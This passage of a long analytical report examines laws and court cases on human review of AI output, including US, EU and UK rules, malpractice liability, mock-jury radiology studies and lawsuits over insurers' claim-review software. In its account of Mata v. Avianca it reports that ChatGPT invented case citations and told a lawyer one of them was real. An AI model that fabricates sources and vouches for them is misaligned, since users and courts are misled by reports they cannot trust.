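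The restriction applies to decisions against the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve care. Anthropic draws the same distinction when it waives review for coverage of care that a clinician has ordered. An insurer that lets its model approve the easy requests and leaves the rest in a long queue may violate the ban on using software to delay care, so it needs enough clinicians to meet the state's deadlines for decisions.

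Other states have passed similar laws with important differences in wording. In Nebraska, AI may not be the "sole basis" for refusing care as medically unnecessary. Texas bars firms that review treatment requests for insurers from using an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement. An insurer whose doctors see the model's recommendation first and usually follow it has a reasonable defence in Nebraska, since the model wasn't the only basis. It would have more trouble in Texas, where the question would be whether the model partly made the decision.

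The EU's AI Act will cover a wider range of decisions, including many about jobs, credit, education and public benefits. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems used in these decisions from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

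Even then, most of these systems won't need a person to approve each output before release, because Article 14 generally allows monitoring instead. A bank could probably comply by having a trained employee watch its model's credit decisions and step in when something looks wrong.

### Laws that lift another duty after review

California's disclosure law lets a clinic send the dizzy patient an AI-written reply that no doctor has read. When clinics and hospitals use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires them to state that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law has applied since 1 January 2025 and doesn't define "read and reviewed".

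The exemption is based on the assumption that a reviewed message is safe enough to send without a warning. In Biro and colleagues' experiment on AI-drafted replies, doctors missed about two thirds of the serious errors, and under this law patients could have received those replies without being told that AI had written them. A notice might have prompted some patients to question the advice. But if every sound reply carried the same notice, patients might learn to ignore it or to distrust their doctor's advice. The exemption also gives clinics only a weak reason to pay for review, because adding a two-sentence notice costs almost nothing, far less than four minutes of a doctor's time.

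The AI Act has a similar exemption for publishers. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated it. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The local news site that turns court records into reports can therefore publish them without review if it labels them as AI-generated.

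The Act doesn't specify what the editor has to check. An editor who corrects the headline has exercised some control, but may not notice that the report names a witness as the defendant. Requiring someone to hold editorial responsibility helps the witness because she knows whom to complain to, but it doesn't make the report more accurate before her employer reads it.

#### Automated decisions in Europe

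Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions based "solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The prohibition doesn't apply if a human genuinely takes part in the decision, although the rest of the GDPR still does.

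This gives companies an incentive to put a person at the end of an automated process. The EU's Court of Justice limited that tactic on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score and erase data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

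The Court of Justice disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would owe her nothing under Article 22.

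If a loan officer sees a low score and types "refused", her involvement doesn't take the score outside Article 22 after SCHUFA, because she did little more than pass it on. The bank has a much better argument that the score falls outside Article 22 if she also reads the applicant's payslips and sometimes lends to people with low scores. The judgment doesn't specify how often she would have to depart from the score. A bank can't settle the matter with a quota, because an officer who approved a random tenth of low-scoring applicants wouldn't be reviewing their applications.

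The UK has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more solely automated decisions if the organisation offers safeguards such as human intervention on request. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so the ICO's criteria for meaningful review matter to British companies.

#### Medical software that a clinician can check

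In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, so a company may need the agency's clearance before selling it. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

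To qualify for this exclusion, software must allow the clinician to review its recommendation, but she doesn't have to do so. A program that suggests a lower dose and displays the guideline, the blood test and the patient's age may qualify even if half its users never look at them. The FDA's guidance treats software for time-critical decisions differently, because a clinician in a hurry can't realistically check the basis for a recommendation. In January 2026 the agency relaxed the guidance, announcing that it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

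Language models don't fit this test well. A model can list the evidence for its advice, and a doctor can check each item, but the list may not be what produced the advice. The list also won't include a drug that the model missed. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so a company that offers dosage advice directly to patients can't rely on it.

### A right to human review after the decision

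California's regulations on automated decisions don't cover a system if a person is properly involved before the company makes a significant decision. Otherwise, the company must tell people about the system in advance and let them opt out of it. According to the National Law Review, the company can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Companies that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

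A large landlord could therefore have an experienced manager assess every application with the help of a score, and owe applicants nothing under this part of the rules. It could also let the software refuse people and handle appeals later. That is probably cheaper if few people appeal, but the landlord then has to write the notices and explain individual decisions on request.

The rules have large gaps. In *A view from DC*, a comparison of the California and Colorado rules, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue. Companies also don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for a hiring or admissions tool used solely to assess people's ability to perform, if the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed insurance from the list of significant decisions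 to make the rules simpler to apply. SB 1120 still protects patients whose insurer refuses care, but these regulations give homeowners no right to appeal an insurer's decision about storm damage.

#### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed what Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes as the first comprehensive state AI law. It would have required those who build or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care, but the governor signed its repeal and replacement on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned at the time, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI could delay it. Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date on 20 November.

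Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. When software materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must tell them within thirty days what part the software played. That person can then ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

For that review, Colorado requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, and understands the main factors behind the software's output. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output", a condition that none of the laws that require review before release contains. This standard, Colorado's strictest, applies only after the decision has been made and only for people who ask for review.

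The review may not apply even to all of them, because a deployer has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law had instead required human review on appeal where "technically feasible", unless an appeal wouldn't be in the person's interest. A lender can almost always find a person to look at a file, so it could rarely have refused under the old condition. Under the new one, it could argue that an hour's review of a $400 loan costs more than the loan earns. The Act doesn't define the phrase, so limiting that argument is left to the Attorney General's rules.

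The Act requires the Attorney General to adopt those rules by 1 January 2027. The office published a first draft, including standards for meaningful human review, on 11 August 2026, and the rules were still an interim draft at the public hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and when the duties begin. The Attorney General's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that this promise isn't binding and doesn't explain which violations it covers.

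Businesses can fairly complain that they may have only weeks to train reviewers under the final rules. People who receive a bad decision are in a weaker position, because only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. An applicant who asks for a review and gets a form letter can't sue under it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also criticises the exemptions for many industries that are likely to use this kind of software.

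Human review before a decision has different legal effects in California and Colorado. Suppose a loan officer understands a model's risk score, reads the whole file and refuses the loan. In California, her involvement takes the lender outside the rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, the score probably still materially influenced the decision, so the applicant gets an explanation and can ask for another review. But Colorado exempts tools that only summarise or organise information without producing a score, recommendation or similar inference, so a summary that leaves out the most important document could determine the outcome without giving the applicant any right to review.

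#### Why an appeal isn't a gate

A decision stays in effect until someone appeals, and by then it may be too late for a review to help. Suppose a Colorado landlord's software wrongly refuses a tenant on 1 March. The landlord has until 31 March to explain the software's role. By then another family may have moved in, and a reviewer who agrees that the refusal was wrong can't give the tenant the flat.

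Appeals also help only the people who file them. Suppose a lender's model refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If one in five of those 50 appeals and the reviewer corrects every mistake, only 10 of the 50 get their loans. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 refusals before they were sent and caught only a third of the errors would help about 17. Appeals would help more people only if more than a third of the wrongly refused applicants filed one.

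A reviewer who hears appeals has fewer cases to read than one who checks decisions before release, and a larger share of them probably contain errors, which should help her stay alert. The applicant can also tell her something that wasn't in the file, such as that a gap in income was maternity leave. For decisions that a company can easily reverse, such as an ordinary loan, a well-run appeal may achieve more for the same effort than review before release, but it is a poor substitute when the harm occurs before the appeal.

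The GDPR combines both approaches. A company may rely on a contract or consent to make a solely automated decision only if it lets the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The table shows where these laws stood in early December 2026.

| Law | What human review does | Status | Meaning of "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Must come before use of an AI treatment plan | In force | Undefined |
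| California SB 1120 | Must come before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | In force | Licensed professional considers the patient's records and circumstances |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Oversight must be possible and staffed | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system |
| California AB 3030 | Removes the AI notice from patient messages | In force | "Read and reviewed", undefined |
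| EU AI Act, published text | Removes the AI label | In force | Undefined |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Takes a decision outside the prohibition | In force | Not defined in the text, but narrowed by SCHUFA |
| US law on medical devices | Takes software outside device regulation if review is possible | In force | Clinician can check the basis of the advice |
| California rules on automated decisions | Before a decision, avoids the rules; afterwards, can replace an opt-out | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Three-part test of knowledge, analysis and authority |
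| Colorado SB 26-189 | Available on request after an adverse decision | From 1 January 2027 | Detailed definition, with rules to follow |

### Lawyers' duty to verify

Lawyers already have to check an AI model's work because they are responsible for whatever they sign. The American Bar Association (ABA), which writes the model ethics rules that most US states have adapted, applied those rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state bars and courts often follow the ABA's reading.

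Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has a tool summarise a large set of contracts needn't read them all if she first tested it on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. This is a form of routing by past performance. The opinion doesn't give a sample size, and any sample can miss errors. If she checked 60 contracts and found no mistakes, the tool's true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 100 wrong summaries in a set of 2,000.

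The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting one, a lawyer must review the model's output, including its citations, and correct any errors. Failing to mention controlling authority counts as an error, so reading the draft is rarely enough. The opinion also allows the lawyer to charge the client for time spent reviewing a draft, so the client may bear the cost of *R* in the routing rule.

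A lawyer's signature on a brief doesn't guarantee that the lawyer checked it, as the best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows. In that case, a passenger sued an airline in federal court in New York over an injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and wrote a brief that cited several cases it had invented. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca was licensed and had full authority to change the text, but he hadn't read any of the cases. He told the court that he had looked at the brief's flow and grammar.

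The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases cited by the other side, and the judge ordered copies. Schwartz, one of the two lawyers who had cited them, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the answer that it was. The two lawyers then filed text generated by ChatGPT as the decisions. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges named on the false opinions. He said there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The lawyers were at fault because they filed the cases without checking them and stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed.

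Many others have done something similar since. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, contained more than 500 decisions from courts around the world by November 2025. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and some ended with a warning, so the total is not a count of fined lawyers. The database also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain them.

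In US federal courts, the main rule is that a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Some judges wanted something more specific. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that a human would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. His requirement is more precise than most of the statutes because it specifies which sources the reviewer must consult. The federal appeals court for the region proposed its own certificate, but dropped the idea in June 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules already covered the problem. LoDuca had indeed broken an existing rule, but after reading only for grammar, he would have found it much harder to sign a certificate that required him to name the database he had used.

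## Whether review makes an organisation easier to defend in court

Suppose the doctor checks a reply about blood pressure tablets, overlooks the second drug and sends it. The patient faints, breaks her hip and sues the clinic. The clinic's lawyers would much rather tell a court that a doctor read the advice than that nobody did. They would argue that courts ask whether the clinic took reasonable care, that having a doctor check each reply is evidence of care, and that the clinic's records prove the doctor checked this one. If they are right, a review gate lowers the clinic's liability even when the reviewer misses the error.

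### Negligence and the standard of care

The patient would probably sue for negligence. She would have to show that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that the clinic's care fell below the required standard, that this caused her injury, and that the injury is one a court can compensate. The standard is what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position or, for a doctor, what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. A clinic that sends bad advice can still win the case, because a careful judgement can turn out to be wrong without being negligent.

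In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it guards against, multiplied by the chance of that harm. The clinic's routing rule is similar, in that skipping review looks careless for drafts about medicines but reasonable for drafts about bills. Courts rarely do this calculation. In a malpractice trial, expert witnesses usually tell the jury what competent doctors do, so if most clinics have a doctor read such replies, a clinic that doesn't will have trouble defending itself.

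Review also lowers liability by preventing injuries. If 30 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the doctor catches a third of them, 20 patients receive bad advice instead of 30. The clinic would then lose more cases with review than without it only if jurors were more than 50% more likely to find against it when a doctor had missed the error. This benefit depends on the catch rate and would exist even if the clinic kept no records.

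### Experiments with mock jurors

The best evidence on how jurors treat a doctor who works with AI comes from radiology. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown, and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

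The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist used an AI system that either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system made errors. Participants then decided whether the radiologist was liable.

In March 2026 the team published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, using the brain case again. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives a clot-dissolving drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. In the version given to 142 of the 282 participants, the radiologist reads the scan once, after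 seeing the AI's result. In the version given to the other 140, the radiologist reads it before seeing the result and again afterwards. Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| Experiment | What participants read about the brain scan | Share against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses abnormalities | About 33% |
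| 2025 | The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 75% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row. The share who found against the radiologist was about 25 percentage points higher when the AI had correctly warned of the bleeding than when the AI had also missed it. The 2026 experiment produced almost the same figure for a radiologist who overruled a correct warning after one reading, which makes the finding more credible. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's output, the share was 22 points lower. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts is roughly 11 to 33 points, so the effect is probably real but could be modest.

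Bernstein attributed the "AI penalty" to people thinking that AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". That may be part of it, but a juror could also think that a warning gave the radiologist a good reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the system is wrong. If it flags 100 scans and only five show bleeding, a radiologist who disagrees with a flag will usually be right. Bernstein said that people who know an AI makes errors have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

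It is less clear why reading the scan twice helped. Participants may have credited the radiologist for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these explanations. If jurors mainly care about the independent first opinion, a second look after the AI's result would be much less useful to a hospital.

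#### From a written case to a real trial

Participants in these experiments read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, including experts hired by each side, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, noted that one limit of the second study is that it cannot predict real outcomes. It also noted that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

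Juries decide as a group, so the percentage of individuals against the radiologist also can't be read as a percentage of verdicts. If twelve people were drawn at random from a group in which 75% were against the radiologist, at least seven of them would be against the radiologist about 95% of the time, compared with about 47% of the time if the share were 53%. The gap between the two versions could therefore be wider in verdicts if juries tend to follow their initial majority, or narrower if a good expert witness persuades everyone.

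Most malpractice cases are settled out of court and never reach a jury, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Expected verdicts still affect settlements. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the second study, said such findings could help a hospital decide whether to settle.

The largest gap for the clinic is that neither experiment included an AI output released without human review, so they can't show how much a reviewer helps. They also didn't test a doctor who approves a model's bad advice. In the closest case, the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleeding, and half of the participants still found against the radiologist, so an expert's involvement doesn't guarantee winning. That share was slightly lower than for a radiologist working without AI, but the difference could be chance.

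### Cigna's bulk refusals

The radiologist in those experiments looked at the scan, but plaintiffs in two lawsuits against American health insurers allege that the reviewers hardly looked at anything.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna covers the test or treatment. When it wasn't, company doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas a four-minute review of each claim would have taken 20,000 hours.

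One refusal went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician suspected he had a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test. The medical director who signed the refusal letter had refused about 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

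PxDx is a matching list, much simpler than a language model. Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company told ProPublica that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete".

Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create the system, defended it on grounds of cost, because reviewing every refusal by hand would have required many more medical directors. Former executives said that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. That is a fair reason not to review small claims, but Cigna could also have avoided the cost of review by paying them. ProPublica found that it had paid for one nerve test without review until 2014, when it decided to add the test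 to the list, expecting to save about $2.4 million a year.

Policyholders who sued Cigna in California rely partly on the wording of their health plans, which promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because its doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of California's rule that only a competent, licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. They say a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

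This was an early ruling, so the judge had to assume that most of the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) stressed that he didn't decide whether they were. He also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

The case is still far from a verdict, as the court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Two of the six named plaintiffs remained by late August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of policyholders, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

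### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns older patients who needed nursing care after leaving hospital. They had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under the US public programme for older people. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care too early.

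UnitedHealth disputes this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said the program is "used as a guide" to the help a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* adds that Optum says qualified physicians decide whether care is necessary.

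A physician's signature is weak evidence that the physician made the decision if they had no freedom to disagree. The health news outlet STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's projection, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Applied to each patient, that target would leave reviewers almost no room for judgement, but if it applied to the average across many patients, they could extend some stays and shorten others. The court hasn't yet decided what role the program played.

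UnitedHealth said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' legal claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise. The surviving claims in the Cigna case also concern a promise.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs seek compensation for the care they were refused and also for their insurance, which they argue was overpriced because the company used nH Predict instead of the claims review it had promised. UnitedHealth wanted to rely on a doctrine that generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. In September 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let it amend its defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District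 of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek class status and a date of about 6 December 2027 by which the case should be ready for trial. Those dates may change, because the judge later extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others.

Neither suit is for negligence, so they don't directly test whether a jury would accept a quick review as reasonable care. They do show that promising review can create liability. If a clinic's website tells patients that a doctor reads every reply, a patient who received an unread one has a complaint she wouldn't have had without that promise. A clinic that doesn't have enough doctors to read every reply should change the website before it sends any unread.

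### Review records as evidence

Cigna's records have helped it in court. A medical officer, Julie Kessel, stated under oath that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient and the healthcare provider. Cigna had no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found that PxDx hadn't decided their claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use. A clinic with a complete log can similarly show which replies a doctor read and which version of each the patient received.

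But records were also the basis of the plaintiffs' case. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx claims each had handled, and ProPublica used such internal records to report the speed of the reviews. The clinic's log could be used against it in the same way. If a doctor approved 300 replies between nine and ten in the morning, the log would prove that she approved each one and that she had an average of twelve seconds to read it.

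In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations and pay records for the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about post-hospital care. The company must also produce its internal AI review board's files on the nH Predict program and the names of the board's members. Some of the documents go back to January 2017, more than two years before the company began using the program, because the plaintiffs want to compare its practices before and after. The judge cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the change. The company doesn't have to disclose the program's source code.

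The plaintiffs will learn more about the reviewers than about the software. How the company trained, paid and evaluated its reviewers can show whether they were free to disagree. If it gave them bonuses for fast approvals, their signatures would be weaker evidence of careful review, even if they had signed off on every output.

A record can also show that a reviewer overruled a correct warning. In the mock-jury experiments, radiologists fared worst when they had done this. It might help if the reviewer had noted the reason for disagreeing, for example that a dark patch on the scan matched one from two years earlier, but the researchers didn't test this.

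The recorded first opinion that protected the radiologist in 2026 could weaken the defence in another case. Suppose a radiologist sees bleeding on the first reading, the AI reports a clear scan, and the radiologist changes the report to match. If the bleeding was real, the log proves that an expert had the right answer and abandoned it. The legal protection is therefore less simple than the 22-point difference suggests. The practice may still be worth adopting, because the hospital could also use the log to learn where its AI misleads people.

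Without records, the clinic could not show that anyone opened the draft. Its records should also include details that distinguish a real review from a formality, such as what evidence the screen displayed and how long the doctor had. The clinic also has to read them. If a manager receives a monthly report of twelve-second reviews and does nothing, the clinic's position is worse, because the plaintiff can then show that the clinic knew about them.

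### Who takes the blame

The clinic, its doctor and the lab that made the model could all be liable for the same wrong reply. The labs' terms assign that responsibility to their customers and the customers' reviewers, but those terms bind only the lab and its customer, so a patient who never agreed to them may still try to sue the lab.

In a clinic, the employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, and malpractice insurance often covers the damages. A malpractice payment can still affect the doctor's career, because American insurers must report payments made on a doctor's behalf to a federal database that hospitals check before hiring. A licensing board can also discipline the doctor, but it has no comparable power over a software company.

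The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". She argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Many early accounts blamed them. A doctor whose review screen leaves out the other clinic's prescriptions is in much the same position. She approves a reply that fits everything she can see, and if the patient later falls, the log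 shows that she approved it.

The worry is strongest when other people set the conditions of the review. A reviewer doesn't usually choose the model, design the screen, or decide how many drafts arrive in an hour. If she refuses to approve replies she has no time to read, the queue grows and her manager complains, but if she approves them, she takes responsibility for errors she had no realistic chance of finding.

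Defenders of this arrangement reply that somebody must be answerable. An injured patient needs someone to explain the decision and someone to pay, and a model can do neither. Doctors already take responsibility for work they didn't do, such as a trainee's notes. The prospect of blame also gives a reviewer a reason to read carefully. Without this arrangement, the lab could blame the clinic's instructions, the clinic could blame the model, and the doctor could blame both.

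That reply is right that responsibility shouldn't disappear, but this doesn't mean the reviewer should carry all of it. Blame can make a doctor read more carefully only if she has time to read. If an injury results from a quota of 300 drafts an hour, holding the person who set the quota responsible is more likely to prevent the next one. If it results from a defect that the lab knew about and didn't disclose, the lab is the one that could have fixed it. A doctor who approved a dangerous dose despite having the full record and ten minutes to read it has much less reason to object to being blamed.

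Employers can reduce the problem without waiting for courts. The clinic could agree in writing to cover its reviewers' legal costs when they follow its procedure, and give them a button that returns a draft marked "not enough time" or "not enough information". Each use would create a record that the clinic was warned, which gives managers a reason to respond. The record also protects the doctor because it shows whether she lacked time or information.

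### When the defensible choice isn't the safer one

Fear of blame can make reviewers agree with an AI they believe is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree, because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". When they agree anyway, patients suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests.

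In the stroke case the harm could be much greater. Suppose an AI wrongly reports bleeding in a patient whose artery is blocked. A radiologist who agrees can't be sued for missing a bleed. But the patient may not get the clot-dissolving drug, and brain tissue dies while the doctors sort out the mistake.

Legal caution can also keep a gate in place after it has stopped helping. In the earlier example of a reviewer who spoils more replies than she corrects, review raised the number of wrong replies from 10 to 27 in every 1,000. Removing the gate would spare 17 patients a wrong reply. But if any of the remaining 10 sued, the clinic would have to tell the court that no doctor had read the reply. A manager who imagines defending such a case will want to keep the reviewer.

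That manager may be wrong even about the clinic's own legal risk. Suppose every wrong reply led to a lawsuit, and the clinic lost every case without a reviewer but only half with one. It would lose 10 cases without the gate and 13 or 14 with it, because the gate makes each case easier to defend but also produces more cases. This assumes the reviewer's mistakes do as much harm as the model's, which often won't be true. Where a statute requires review, the clinic can't remove the gate.

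A safer practice can also look worse in court. Suppose two clinics use the same model to draft replies. The first has its doctors tick a box confirming that they have "carefully reviewed" each draft, but never checks whether they catch errors. The second plants wrong drafts in the queue, finds that its doctors miss two thirds of them, and halves the number of drafts each doctor reads. The second clinic's patients are probably safer. But if one of them is injured, her lawyer may obtain the clinic's own report of how often its doctors missed errors, whereas the first clinic's records would show only that its doctors ticked the box each time.

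Many American states shield some hospital quality reviews from lawsuits so that hospitals will look for their own mistakes. That protection varies, and a clinic shouldn't assume that it covers tests of an AI review queue. The clinic can defend itself better by showing how it acted on the results. A jury could reasonably see a clinic that found a problem and reduced its reviewers' workload as more careful than one that never looked. The results would do the most damage in court if the clinic had filed them and changed nothing.

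A clinic that stops reviewing a class of replies could defend that decision with the same kind of evidence. It would need to show how often the replies were wrong with and without review, how serious the errors were, and what it would do if the model got worse. Under Hand's comparison, a careful person wouldn't take a precaution that adds more harm than it removes. No jury in these studies or lawsuits has decided such a case, so the first clinic to rely on that argument will take a legal risk for its patients' benefit.

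## How reviewers' corrections improve models and policies

When the doctor rewrites the reply to the dizzy patient, she protects only that patient. If nobody uses her correction, the model will probably miss a second drug again, and another doctor will have to catch the error. The clinic can turn her correction into a new instruction, a training example, a test case or a change to the routing rule. Its options depend on what the software saved when she pressed "send".

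### What to record

| Item | The dizzy patient's reply | What the clinic can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Changed | Counting how often doctors approve, change or reject each kind of draft |
| Edit | The draft and the version she sent | Training examples and test cases |
| Reason | "Missed a drug from another clinic" | Grouping errors by cause and choosing a remedy |
| Severity | Could have caused a fall | Fixing the worst errors first and estimating *L* in the routing rule |
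| Time spent | Three minutes | Judging how much an approval is worth, and planning staff |

Software can save each edit, but the doctor has to supply the reason for it and the severity of any error. Clinics will be tempted to leave those two out, but the edit is hard to interpret without them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements in 200 AI-drafted notes, or about nine changes per note. A program can't easily tell which of those changes corrected mistakes and which only suited the doctor's taste.

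Researchers often measure edits to patient messages by "edit distance", the amount of text changed, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Edit distance is a poor guide to safety because changing 50 milligrams to 5 removes only one character, while rewriting a friendly greeting may change forty.

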